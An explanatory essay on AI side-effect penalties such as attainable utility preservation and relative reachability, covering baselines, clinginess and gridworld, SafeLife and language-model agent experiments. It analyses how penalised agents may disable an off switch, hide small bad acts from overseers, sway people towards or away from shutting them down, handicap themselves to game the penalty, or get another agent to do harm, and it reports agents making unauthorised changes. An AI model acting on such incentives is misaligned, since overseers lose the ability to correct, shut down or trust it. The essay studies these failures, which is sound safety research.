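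The stepwise baseline removes the reason to send Ben away, since his visit becomes part of the baseline. But every new action disturbs the weather again, and the agent is penalised each time. At $\beta = 1$, a hundred cooling jobs would incur 1,000 points in penalties. If the agent installs weather control during the first job, it is penalised 10 points for that job's disturbance and 8 for the system, but later jobs disturb nothing. Arbital's weather-control system works this way, preventing penalties for the agent's later actions but not its first. An agent that plans across several tasks also has a reason to influence its programmers to choose less disruptive tasks.

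### Ignoring small or unforeseeable differences

A coarser description of the world helps with some of this. Average temperatures distinguish ordinary cooling from an ice age, while a list of molecules doesn't. But a count of hurricanes wouldn't reveal that the AI had aimed them at cities. Lindner and colleagues add that chaos can affect coarse features too, such as the weather on a particular day. They also note that an advanced system may develop its own representation of the world, which its designers can't keep coarse.

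They also distinguish *typical* actions, which serve many different tasks, from *atypical* ones. A strong penalty makes the agent useless if moving about disturbs everything, but it hardly interferes with ordinary work if only firing a weapon does. Chaos is therefore a problem mainly because it makes typical actions look drastic.

Armstrong and Levinstein's use of probabilities goes further by ignoring effects that the agent can't foresee. Ordinary cooling hardly changes the chance that a hurricane will hit any particular city, while aiming a hurricane changes it a lot. This gives the right answer for the data centre. Arbital objects that an AI might then release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. The protection also weakens as the agent gets better at prediction. An AI that foresees few consequences may behave well in tests, then later find that all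 its actions have enormous foreseeable effects. Lindner and colleagues note that keeping the agent bad at prediction doesn't solve this, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

Krakovna told AXRP that both ways of treating such butterfly effects cause trouble. If they aren't penalised, an agent can pursue large changes through them, and if they are penalised, they produce strange incentives. She leaned towards discouraging them even when they are beneficial, because people can't follow what the agent is doing. For example, nobody watching would understand why an AI served Charlie apricots when he wanted biscuits if its reason was how he would vote afterwards. She thought rewarding agents for behaving in ways people can understand might remove much of the incentive, but didn't know whether it would work.

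## Does penalising changes in the agent's own abilities avoid the problem?

Turner's second answer to clinginess, which he called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalises changes in what the agent can achieve rather than changes in the world. A data-centre AI that loses points for every hurricane it moves has a reason to control the weather, even though most hurricanes don't affect what the AI can do.

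An attainable utility is how well the agent could do on some goal from a given state if it tried. Turner compared it to the money you could make over the next year by acting as well as possible, rather than the money you have now.

### The formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give a compact version. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did its best at that goal. With $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty is

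$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

and the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Here $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. The scale is usually the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$. Without it, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty, even though the goals would be the same.

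Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. One auxiliary goal is to arrange flowers in the vase, and the other is to reach the window. If the robot stands still, it remains able to earn 8 on the flowers and 12 on the window, so the scale is 20.

| Action | Flowers | Window | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk round the vase | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0.1 |
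| Knock the vase over | 0 | 13 | 9 | 0.45 |

If the direct route earns 0.9 and the longer one 0.8, then with $\lambda$ at 1 the robot scores 0.45 for knocking the vase over and 0.7 for walking round it, so it prefers to walk round without being told that breaking things is bad. Turner said on AXRP in 2021 that the designer gives the agent only a partial goal, such as crossing the room, which doesn't cover breaking things or interfering with other agents.

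The auxiliary goals don't have to be things the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They think of design as repeatedly writing a reward, seeing what goes wrong and writing a better one. A better reward is useless if the agent has already destroyed what it would need to pursue that reward. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and the right goal may be one of them. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps this argument and calls the resulting behaviour *conservative agency*.

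Relative reachability is a special case. It has one auxiliary goal for each possible state, namely to get there, and it counts only losses.

### Why measure ability?

Turner argued from everyday judgements about what is a big deal that an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously but matter to no one. Losing your keys can ruin your day, though it changes almost nothing physically. A \$20,000 bonus feels just as important to somebody who has no idea what matter is made of. Turner therefore concluded that a list of objects or particles is the wrong place to look for impact.

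However, AUP measures the agent's ability, not people's. Turner used the agent's ability as a stand-in because people's ability is complicated to define. Rohin Shah pointed out that penalising changes in what people can achieve would stop an AI from ever helping anyone, and he expected the stand-in to have the same fault to the extent that it matched people's ability.

Turner and colleagues mostly used a discount factor of 0.996. At that rate, filling a vase ten steps away retains about 0.96 of its full value, and filling one 10,000 steps away retains about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The agent therefore has practically no reason to stop somebody from breaking the distant vase, under any baseline.

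This works only if the agent has to reach the vase to earn the reward. A goal that gives reward for every moment that a certain vase in Lima is intact loses all its value when the vase breaks, wherever the agent is. The random goals in the 2019 experiments were of this kind, because they assigned a reward to each complete state of a tiny world. Turner expected agents in realistic settings to have auxiliary goals about what they observe, which would exclude most of these cases.

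Other choices of auxiliary goals cause problems too. Shah described a set in which every goal gives zero reward whenever the vases and flowerpots are broken. An agent that starts with them already broken is then never penalised. Turner agreed that this was possible, but expected most sets of goals to work in practice, because nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more power and resources. Another reader suggested that if the auxiliary goals depend only on how people behave, an agent could avoid the penalty while killing everyone and replacing them with robots that behave the same way.

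### The colleague and the off switch

A vase in the same room is a harder case, because the robot's options do change when somebody breaks it. Suppose a colleague is about to knock over the vase from the first example. The robot can let this happen, or hold the colleague back. On another day, the colleague is about to switch the robot off, which would reduce both attainable utilities to zero, and the robot can disable the switch. These are the penalties before scaling, with rollouts long enough to include what the colleague does:

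| | Compared with the current state | Compared with a no-op, only losses count | Compared with a no-op, all differences count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the colleague break the vase | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the colleague back | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Let the colleague press the switch | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Disable the switch | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In the first column the robot is still just as clingy, even though the penalty depends entirely on its own abilities. The starting-state baseline gives the same numbers if nothing else has changed, and in the 2019 experiments an agent with that baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person. So measuring ability makes an agent indifferent to remote events, but preventing interference nearby depends on the comparison with a no-op.

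Shutdown is the worst case for a measure of ability because it removes all of the agent's options, while most of what people do affects only a few. Turner said he liked the idea of comparing with the current state and kept returning to it, but that it seemed to give the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. As the table shows, the colleague pressing the off switch causes the largest possible change in the agent's abilities, and under this comparison the agent is penalised for that change unless it prevents it.

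Comparing with a no-op removes that reason to disable the switch. But if only losses of ability count, the penalty is zero whether or not the robot disables the switch. The robot then disables it, because it would earn no task reward once switched off. For this reason, Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well. If the robot does nothing, it will be switched off and lose all its abilities, so staying on counts as a large gain and carries a large penalty.

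In 2018 Turner worked through a small case. A robot stands on the leftmost of three squares, and its task is to be there. It has three auxiliary goals, one for each square, and each is worth 1 while the robot is on and 0 once it is off. He averaged the changes over the goals and divided by the penalty for a tiny reference act, such as making one paperclip, which he set at 0.5. If a person has a 95% chance of switching the robot off, then:

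- disabling the switch changes each attainable utility by 0.95 on average, which gives a penalty of 1.9;
- shutting itself down makes a difference only in the 5% of cases where the person would have left it on, which gives a penalty of 0.1.

The task is worth at most 1, so the robot leaves the switch alone. It also has no reason to switch itself off. Suppose the robot had thought a shutdown was very unlikely and then saw the person take out the switch. It would recalculate, and the penalty for disabling the switch would rise to about 1.9.

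The result depends on how much impact the designers allow. Turner's formula also divides the penalty by a budget, which was 1 here. With a budget of 3, the penalty for disabling the switch would be only about 0.63, and the robot would expect to gain 0.95 on its task by staying on, so it would disable the switch.

A reader asked about an agent that people will soon put in a box, where it can do very little, unless it seizes control. The reader suggested that the penalty would favour seizing control, since that preserves the agent's abilities. Turner answered that the penalty favours the box, because the agent ends up there by default.

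Krakovna wasn't sure that counting gains was a good idea. Nothing in the simulated world shows whether the switch is a supervisor's signal or an obstacle that the agent ought to remove, and a penalty on gains discourages removing it in both cases. She thought the agent would need more information about where the obstacle came from. She also worried that the penalty would make agents settle for worse solutions than safety required. That is a drawback, but a robot that waits for permission to clear an obstacle seems preferable to one that treats its supervisor as an obstacle.

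### Acting so that nobody reaches for the switch

In the example so far, the colleague was going to press the switch whatever the agent did. But people also switch machines off because of what the machines do, and then the shutdown happens only in the world where the agent acted.

In the three-square example, suppose an action raises the chance of a shutdown from 0 to 20%. The action changes every attainable utility by 0.2, and the penalty is 0.4. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid alarming people. Turner called this an *approval incentive* and hoped it would give the agent a limited awareness of what people value, without anyone having to specify those values. Designers could strengthen the incentive by promising not to switch the agent off unless it behaved badly.

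The same penalty disappears if nobody finds out what the robot did. Turner acknowledged that an agent of this kind would do small bad things only if it was practically certain that people wouldn't notice, and he listed concealment alongside clinginess among the ways to cheat the measure. Since gains in ability count too, an action that reassures somebody who had a 20% chance of switching the robot off also carries a penalty of 0.4. The penalty therefore discourages the robot from making people either more or less likely to switch it off.

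Shah objected that nearly any action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, in which case the agent could do nothing. A flat penalty of 1.01 for every action except the no-op would meet almost all of Turner's requirements for an impact measure, but it would make the agent useless. Turner replied that this might be true. In about two months of work, he had concentrated on making sure that the measure blocked every harmful plan, and he expected that somebody could relax it later.

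Turner meant *intent verification*, his check that each action serves the task, to deal with concealment and with restraining people in advance. Any action that doesn't make the task more achievable than doing nothing would incur a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the whole task is worth. The robot that locks the common room so that nobody rearranges the furniture would fail this check, because the lock doesn't help to install the coffee machine. But the AI that publishes a drug trial in obscure prose would pass, because the obscure report still gets the trial published.

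A stricter rule would allow only the actions that an agent with no penalty would choose. That would exclude the obscure report if writing it took extra effort, but not if both versions of the report were equally easy to write. Turner thought some form of the idea would probably work, but he had no proof.

He was more confident about clinginess itself, and wrote in 2018 that serious clinginess made no sense for these agents. They have no general reason to stop people from doing things, he argued, and doing nothing always gives the smallest penalty. This holds for people who aren't responding to the agent, but for those who are, the claim depends on intent verification and on the risk of getting caught deterring the agent.

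### Too willing to accept the default

Daniel Filan worried that the agent would fail to help people when they needed it. Suppose an earthquake is about to strike the engineers in San Francisco who supervise the agent. If the agent does nothing, they lose control over it, and it becomes freer to pursue almost any goal. Warning them would preserve their control and so lower the agent's attainable utilities compared with doing nothing, which the measure would count as a large impact. Filan argued that an impact budget large enough to allow the warning would generally also be large enough to allow the agent to cause the disaster.

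Turner agreed about disasters that would end people's control. He had been thinking of smaller and more remote disasters, and he expected such an agent to help with those if that was its task. He did not think saving humanity was a job for a low-impact agent, and preferred to use one as an adviser that could help people design something better.

Filan also noticed that the penalty discourages the agent from fixing its own mistakes. After a drastic accident, repairing the damage counts as impact, as closing the front door would for the shopping robot. Turner thought this was desirable, because an agent that has just misjudged the world shouldn't trust its next idea either and should stop and let people clean up. Filan answered that people might take a long time to notice, and that many accidents, such as earthquakes, don't come from errors in the agent's model.

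### An agent that ties its own hands

A measure of ability also depends on which actions the agent has, and the agent controls that. Armstrong's example of the blue and red buttons relies on this. In AUP's terms, the robot's only auxiliary goal is pressing the red button.

Take a discount factor of 0.9. The robot starts seven squares from the red button, and the direct route to the blue one brings it within three squares of the red and then back out to seven. As it approaches, the value of the red goal rises from $0.9^7$ to $0.9^3$, and as it leaves, the value falls again. The penalties along the way add up to

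$$2\,(0.9^3 - 0.9^7) \approx 0.50$$

Suppose the robot first disables, for 14 turns, the one move that would take it onto the red button. The earliest it could press the button is then turn 15, so the value of the red goal changes once, from $0.9^7$ to $0.9^{15}$, for a penalty of about 0.27. After that, the robot can take the direct route with no further penalty. Wherever it goes during those turns, it can get back beside the red button in time, so a step and a no-op leave the goal equally achievable.

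The restriction nearly halves the penalty but makes nobody safer, because the robot was never going to press the red button. In most cases of time inconsistency, an agent restricts itself to prevent something it would later want to do. Here the robot rules out an action that matters only in calculating the penalty.

Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, considered two possible causes of the inconsistency. One is the stepwise baseline, which resets at every turn. The other is that the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve by choosing the best of its available actions. The second explanation is correct. If a penalty depends only on the previous state, the current state and a prediction that the agent's choice of actions can't alter, it is an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximises it gains nothing by reducing its later choices. $Q_i$ doesn't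 meet this condition because it is a maximum over the agent's available actions, and the agent can remove some of those actions.

Relative reachability has the same flaw, because reachability is also a maximum over what the agent could do. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of physical quantities doesn't have this flaw, but it requires the designer to describe the world. A designer who penalises changes in the agent's abilities instead, to avoid arguments about fans and air molecules, gets a penalty that the agent can reduce by handicapping itself.

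But Armstrong added that, instead of removing "go south" from the robot's actions, we could describe a new state of the world in which going south has the same effect as doing nothing. The robot then meets the formal definition of consistency, because it never changes its set of actions, yet it puts itself into that state and behaves as before. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't rule out the behaviour.

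Turner thought the example pointed to a key problem. He expected that solving it without bringing back interference or offsetting would bring the field much closer to dealing with agents that delegate their work to others.

### What Turner took back

In 2018, Turner graded his proposal against a list of requirements for a safe impact measure. He gave it a tick for avoiding both clinginess and scapegoating, for preventing offsetting and for being consistent over time. A tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true", and he based the one for clinginess on the informal argument about intent verification. He has since added a note to the list saying that he no longer endorses this way of grading impact measures.

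In a later review of the 2018 proposal, he kept the central idea but thought he had explained it badly. By then he considered power-seeking the worst feature of agents that pursue goals, and he restated the proposal more simply as penalising the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. This version needs no auxiliary goals and no knowledge of human values. Because it penalises only increases in power, it also gives the agent no reason to resist people who reduce its power.

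One critic objected that the task and the penalty then conflict directly. Depending on the penalty's weight, the agent would either do nothing or pursue its reward as if there were no penalty.

Turner also came to doubt that impact measures would be useful in practice. He thought that even with a perfect measure, somebody would eventually set the permitted impact too high. He broadly accepted other researchers' pessimism about using these measures to make advanced AI safe, but defended the research for what it had taught him about power-seeking.

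He also corrects his early posts for treating a reward function as a statement of what the agent wants. He now calls this a misconception that can seriously damage a person's understanding of how AI works. He argues that in many cases a reward acts more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the system during training, and that the trained system need not care about reward at all.

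If he is right, the calculations about clinginess describe an agent that chooses whatever maximises its penalised reward, as a planning program does. A system trained on the same reward might be less clingy than the formula suggests if it never discovered during training that holding people back increases its reward. It might also fail to learn the restraint that a better baseline is supposed to produce. The formula still matters because it determines which behaviour training reinforces, but it doesn't determine what the system will do in situations it didn't encounter in training.

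Researchers still use the method as a starting point. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, describes it as a way to encourage cautious, reversible behaviour, and says that counting gains as well as losses helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. The paper keeps the comparison with a baseline action but lets the designer replace attainable utilities with any scores. If those scores depended on the state of the world instead of the agent's abilities, only the choice of baseline action would keep the agent from interfering with people, near or far.

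## What have experiments shown?

In small simulated grids, agents interfere when the penalty uses the starting-state baseline but not when it uses an inaction baseline, as the theory predicts. Two research groups found this with different penalties. But the people in these grids follow a fixed script, so the experiments can't show how an agent would treat somebody who reacts to it.

The earliest test couldn't have revealed clinginess, because it included no other actors for the agent to obstruct. In 2018 Turner tried whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grids of at most five squares by five. The agent earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and its reward didn't penalise breaking objects along the way. To imitate an imperfect camera, Turner made the agent about 80% sure, on average, of what each object was, and then added noise. Without a whitelist, an agent broke more than 80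 objects over the 100 levels. With a whitelist and a reasonable amount of noise, it finished every level and broke nothing. At the highest noise it failed about 10 levels.

### Sushi, vases and boxes

In the 2019 version of their relative reachability work, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in several small grids using *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each state and updates it after every step. Each agent played 10,000 short episodes, exploring gradually less over the first 9,000 and not at all after that. They combined the three baselines with three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) and ran each combination with 20 random seeds. On their scale, 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the fault that the grid is meant to expose.

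In the sushi grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching its goal, and the route that knocks the dish off the belt is as long as the route that doesn't. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually missed the dish. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. With either inaction baseline, all three measures scored close to 1.

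The vase grid tests for offsetting, because an agent that saves the vase has the rest of a 20-step episode to put it back. The starting-state baseline did well because the vase was intact at the start. The initial inaction baseline led to offsetting under most measures, but the stepwise baseline never did.

| Grid and measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
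| Sushi, unreachability | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Sushi, relative reachability or attainable utility | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase, relative reachability with discounting | Keeps it safe | Puts it back | Keeps it safe |
| Vase, relative reachability without discounting, only losses count | Keeps it safe | Keeps it safe | Keeps it safe |

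In the vase grid, agents penalised only for losses in discounted attainable utility unexpectedly avoided offsetting in some cases under the initial inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues thought this was probably because the agents had not finished learning.

An agent with no penalty does well in both grids (it scored 0.98 with the vase), so they can show only the harm a penalty does. A third grid tests whether a penalty helps. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it later. The unpenalised agent scored 0. Agents penalised for unreachability also scored 0 with every baseline, because neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 with all three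 baselines. With these two measures, the starting-state baseline therefore prevents the agent's own irreversible side effects and fails only when something else in the world moves on its own.

Because the experimenters tuned the penalty weights on the hidden score, the failures are more convincing than the successes. The starting-state agents scored 0 in the sushi grid even at the best of eight weights. The scores near 1 may be slightly inflated. Some of these penalties don't discourage taking the dish, so they give the agent no reason to score above the unpenalised agent's 0.8. Some of the improvement could come from picking the luckiest of eight weights, or from errors in the agents' estimates, learned from experience, of which states they could reach.

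The two routes are equally long, so the grid detects even a tiny incentive to interfere but can't measure its size.

### The pallet and the off switch

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2019 with five grids. In the one that tests for interference, a pallet slides towards a person, and the agent can block it on the way to its own goal. The other four contain, respectively, a crate that can get stuck in a corner, a person pacing back and forth whom the agent might bump into, an off switch, and a vase on a belt. An agent earned 1 point for finishing its task and lost 2 on a hidden score if it showed the fault that the grid tested for, so finishing with the fault was worth −1 and doing nothing was worth 0.

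Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. They used 30 random auxiliary goals, whose values an earlier agent had learned over 6,000 episodes. The experimenters changed one part of AUP at a time to find out which design choices mattered.

| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
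| Full AUP (stepwise, all differences count) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with the initial inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability (initial inaction, only losses count) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

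The second and third agents in the table provide the clearest evidence that the baseline causes interference. They have the same auxiliary goals, weight and ability to plan, but only the one with the starting-state baseline acted to stop the pallet. Relative reachability failed two grids, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. They attributed AUP's better results more to those two choices than to measuring attainable utility.

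In the crate grid, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from getting the crate stuck in the corner. If the values of different goals were mostly unrelated, the designers would have needed a very large number of goals before one happened to protect the crate.

The two groups got different results in the off-switch grid. The episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables the switch within two steps. Turner and colleagues found that an AUP agent with the starting-state baseline disabled the switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with that baseline left the switch alone under every penalty they tested, probably because disabling it is irreversible.

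The choice of penalty weight may explain the disagreement. The best possible behaviour in this grid is to leave the task unfinished, so an agent penalised too heavily to do anything gets the highest possible score. Turner and colleagues fixed the weight at 0.67, whereas Krakovna and colleagues tuned it, which could easily have selected a weight that makes the agent useless elsewhere.

No such tuning fixed the penalties that combined the initial inaction baseline with counting only losses. Those agents disabled the switch, because staying on counts as a gain, which these penalties ignore. When the measure counted all differences, the agents left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues didn't test the stepwise baseline in this grid, because their method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic environment. They noted that the pattern disappeared in another grid, where an interruption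 leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

### When the agent has to estimate the penalty

All these agents had help that a real one wouldn't get, including a perfect model of what follows from a no-op. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that instead estimated the effect of a no-op from their own experience, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had never tried one. These agents earned extra reward for keeping possible later tasks achievable, either with or without the filter that removes tasks nobody could have done by default. The results were similar to those with a perfect model.

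The researchers also chose the weight differently, taking the largest value at which the agent still earned its full task reward. A designer could do this in practice, without access to a hidden score. Any incentive to interfere is also most likely to show up when the weight is large. In this version of the sushi grid, the agent can disturb the dish only by taking a longer route than the direct one.

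| Extra reward | Interference per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Later tasks, exact values, no filter | 1 |
| Later tasks, exact values, with filter | 0 |
| Later tasks, values estimated by a neural network, no filter | 0.64 |
| Later tasks, values estimated by a neural network, with filter | 0.05 |

The exact agents learned the optimal policy under the formula, so their scores of 1 and 0 confirm the mathematics. The other two rows better indicate what a designer might get. In those rows, a small neural network estimated how well the agent could do on each later task, and the results are averages over 50 seeds. Approximation made the unfiltered agent less clingy than its exact counterpart and the filtered agent slightly more clingy. The filtered agent disturbed the sushi in about one episode in twenty, whereas an agent with no extra reward never did.

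The same network was less successful at preventing side effects, which was the purpose of the reward. In a grid with three boxes and three coins, an agent with no extra reward caused three side effects per episode, and the network reduced that to about one. The exact method ran out of memory in that grid. With two boxes, the exact method caused no side effects, and the network caused about one every two episodes. The filter made no difference in any of these grids because only the agent changes anything in them.

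### A world that changes by itself

An environment with a few dozen states can expose an incentive, but it cannot show whether an agent in a richer world would find and follow it. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a larger test built from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce patterns that stay still, blink, travel or spread.

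The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove living cells. Its tasks include building patterns in marked squares and removing red cells. Green patterns stand in the way and are easily ruined. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep creating yellow cells at random. The yellow patterns soon grow back if the agent walks through them.

To score side effects, the designers run each level again without the agent. For each kind of cell, they average its density across the board over 1,000 steps in both runs, then calculate how far the cells would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This amounts to an initial inaction baseline, used for grading and hidden from the agent. Because the spawners are random, yellow cells get a score of about 0.1 even if the agent never touches them.

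Wainwright and Eckersley trained neural-network agents with a simple penalty based on the starting state. An agent lost points whenever a cell changed from its starting value and got them back if it restored the cell. They tested the agents on 100 levels of each type, ten times each. These are the results for removing red cells in levels with spawners:

| Penalty weight | Task performance | Steps taken | Disruption of green cells | Disruption of yellow cells |
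|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At a weight of 0.5 the agent still did most of its task, but it stayed in the level more than seven times as long and destroyed nearly all the yellow patterns. Each new yellow cell lowered its score, and destroying the cell restored the lost points. Wainwright and Eckersley observed that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new patterns. Nobody in the level objects to this, as a sushi customer would, but it is the clinginess towards natural change that Amodei and colleagues predicted, and the agent had to discover the behaviour for itself.

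At a weight of 1.5 the interference disappeared because the agent did very little, even though the formula gives it more reason to kill yellow cells at that weight. According to Wainwright and Eckersley, the penalty arrives soon after the start of each level and looks random to the agent, which obscures the reward for the task. This supports Turner's later warning that a reward doesn't settle what a trained system will do. So does the building task, where disruption of yellow cells with spawners present stayed around 0.1 at weights up to 1 and reached only 0.27 at 1.5. Perhaps an agent that has learned to remove red cells easily starts removing yellow ones, while an agent that builds things has had less practice at removing cells.

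Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in the same game. Writing 30 random goals for billions of states was infeasible, so they derived a single goal from the agent's own observations. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect after each action, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty.

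Only one of the four tasks tested, a building task with spawners, takes place in a world that changes by itself. Compared with an agent with no penalty, AUP earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects there. An agent with a starting-state penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

AUP did less well in the three static tasks, where its side effects ranged from 28% to about 75% of the unpenalised agent's. The starting-state penalty prevented more damage than AUP in two of them, though it earned less reward. In a static world, the number of changed cells is close to the number of damaged green cells, so that penalty was close to the hidden score.

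These results favour an inaction baseline in a changing world, but they don't isolate the baseline's effect. The two penalties also measure different things, and the experiment never tested AUP with a starting-state baseline. The side-effect score counts only green cells, so an AUP agent that destroyed every spawner could have received the same score as one that left them alone. The result is therefore evidence that the agent was careful, but it doesn't show that the agent avoided clinginess.

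It isn't clear why AUP worked as well as it did. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty might also be guiding the agent towards its task, since the AUP agent sometimes learned faster than the unpenalised one. To their surprise, agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, the reverse of what they had seen in the small grids. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training, except in one set of runs that used a new level for every episode. With a high enough penalty weight, the agents stopped moving.

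### Side effects in language-model agents

Language-model agents work among other people's files, messages and machines, and they have real side effects there. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gave agents access to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and in its tests GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake and couldn't recover it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and counted every change that went beyond what the user had authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where the agent achieved its goal. They were most likely when instructions were ambiguous, but the rate was still 8.4% in tasks where the instructions were clear and the risk of overstepping came from how the data fitted together. Because the study judged changes against the user's permission, its designers had to define what was allowed in each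 task, which an impact measure is supposed to make unnecessary.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond when a person wrongly accuses them of a mistake. The agent has done a piece of work correctly, or has found it already done, and can't access the facts that would refute the accusation. It should leave the work alone and ask for evidence, but in the worst case agents damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to confess and then carry out the "repair". Stronger models often investigated, found evidence that the work was right, and damaged it anyway. The damage comes from deferring to a person too readily, which is nearly the opposite of clinginess.

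Neither study trained agents with an impact penalty, so neither could show whether such a penalty would make a language-model agent obstruct people. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* does apply an AUP-style penalty, with a cautious default action as the baseline, to agents that edit code or play text-based games. Violations stayed close to the rate the designers specified, but we can't use that rate to distinguish harm the penalty prevented from interference it caused.

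### Inaction without clinginess

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports a failure that is easy to mistake for clinginess. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In one version, the model lost points for every step that produced an error and earned nothing for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. Li and Shi call this failure the *inaction trap*, because the surest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing.

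The penalty covers only the model's own errors, so the model would gain nothing by stopping somebody else from writing a faulty proof. If the penalty covered everyone's errors in a shared workspace, the model would have a reason to be clingy and lock the other mathematicians out.

Li and Shi's training run also created no interference incentive according to the formal test. The run had no task reward, as the test requires, and a model that does nothing makes no errors and loses no points, so no policy can score higher. A clingy agent in the same position would keep acting, as the agent in SafeLife did when it spent hundreds of extra steps clearing yellow cells.

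Restoring a reward for success prevents this collapse. In a test with real shell commands, Li and Shi trained a smaller model with both a reward for completing tasks and a penalty for destructive actions. It made 0.66 violations per episode, against 3.71 for a model trained on the task reward alone, and took about three times as many productive actions. Both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the test doesn't show how the penalty would affect a capable agent. With a partial remedy, which credited good proof steps as well as penalising failed ones, the model collapsed in two runs and succeeded completely in the third.

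### What nobody in these studies measured

None of these studies tests a language-model agent for interference or scapegoating, though other studies may have. The experiment on agents that grant one another favours comes closest, with several agents and a penalty. But it measured the harm in the favours that the penalised agent granted, not whether that agent asked others to do harm on its behalf.

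A test modelled on the sushi grid might have an agent tidy its own files in a shared folder and lose points for every file in the folder that changes. A colleague is due to delete some old drafts that afternoon. The agent has interfered if it withdraws the colleague's permission to delete files or quietly restores the drafts. The experimenters would also need to run the same agent without the penalty, because the unpenalised agent in the sushi grid knocked the dish off the belt in some runs even though it gained nothing by doing so.

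None of the grids can test for scapegoating, because the pallet, the conveyor belt and the pacing person carry on regardless of what the agent does. A test would need a second agent that can respond to the first. Suppose the first agent's task would go faster if a certain database disappeared, and the penalty covers only what that agent deletes itself. The second agent has permission to delete the database and will do so if it gets a plausible request. The experimenters could then count how often the first agent makes that request with and without the penalty.
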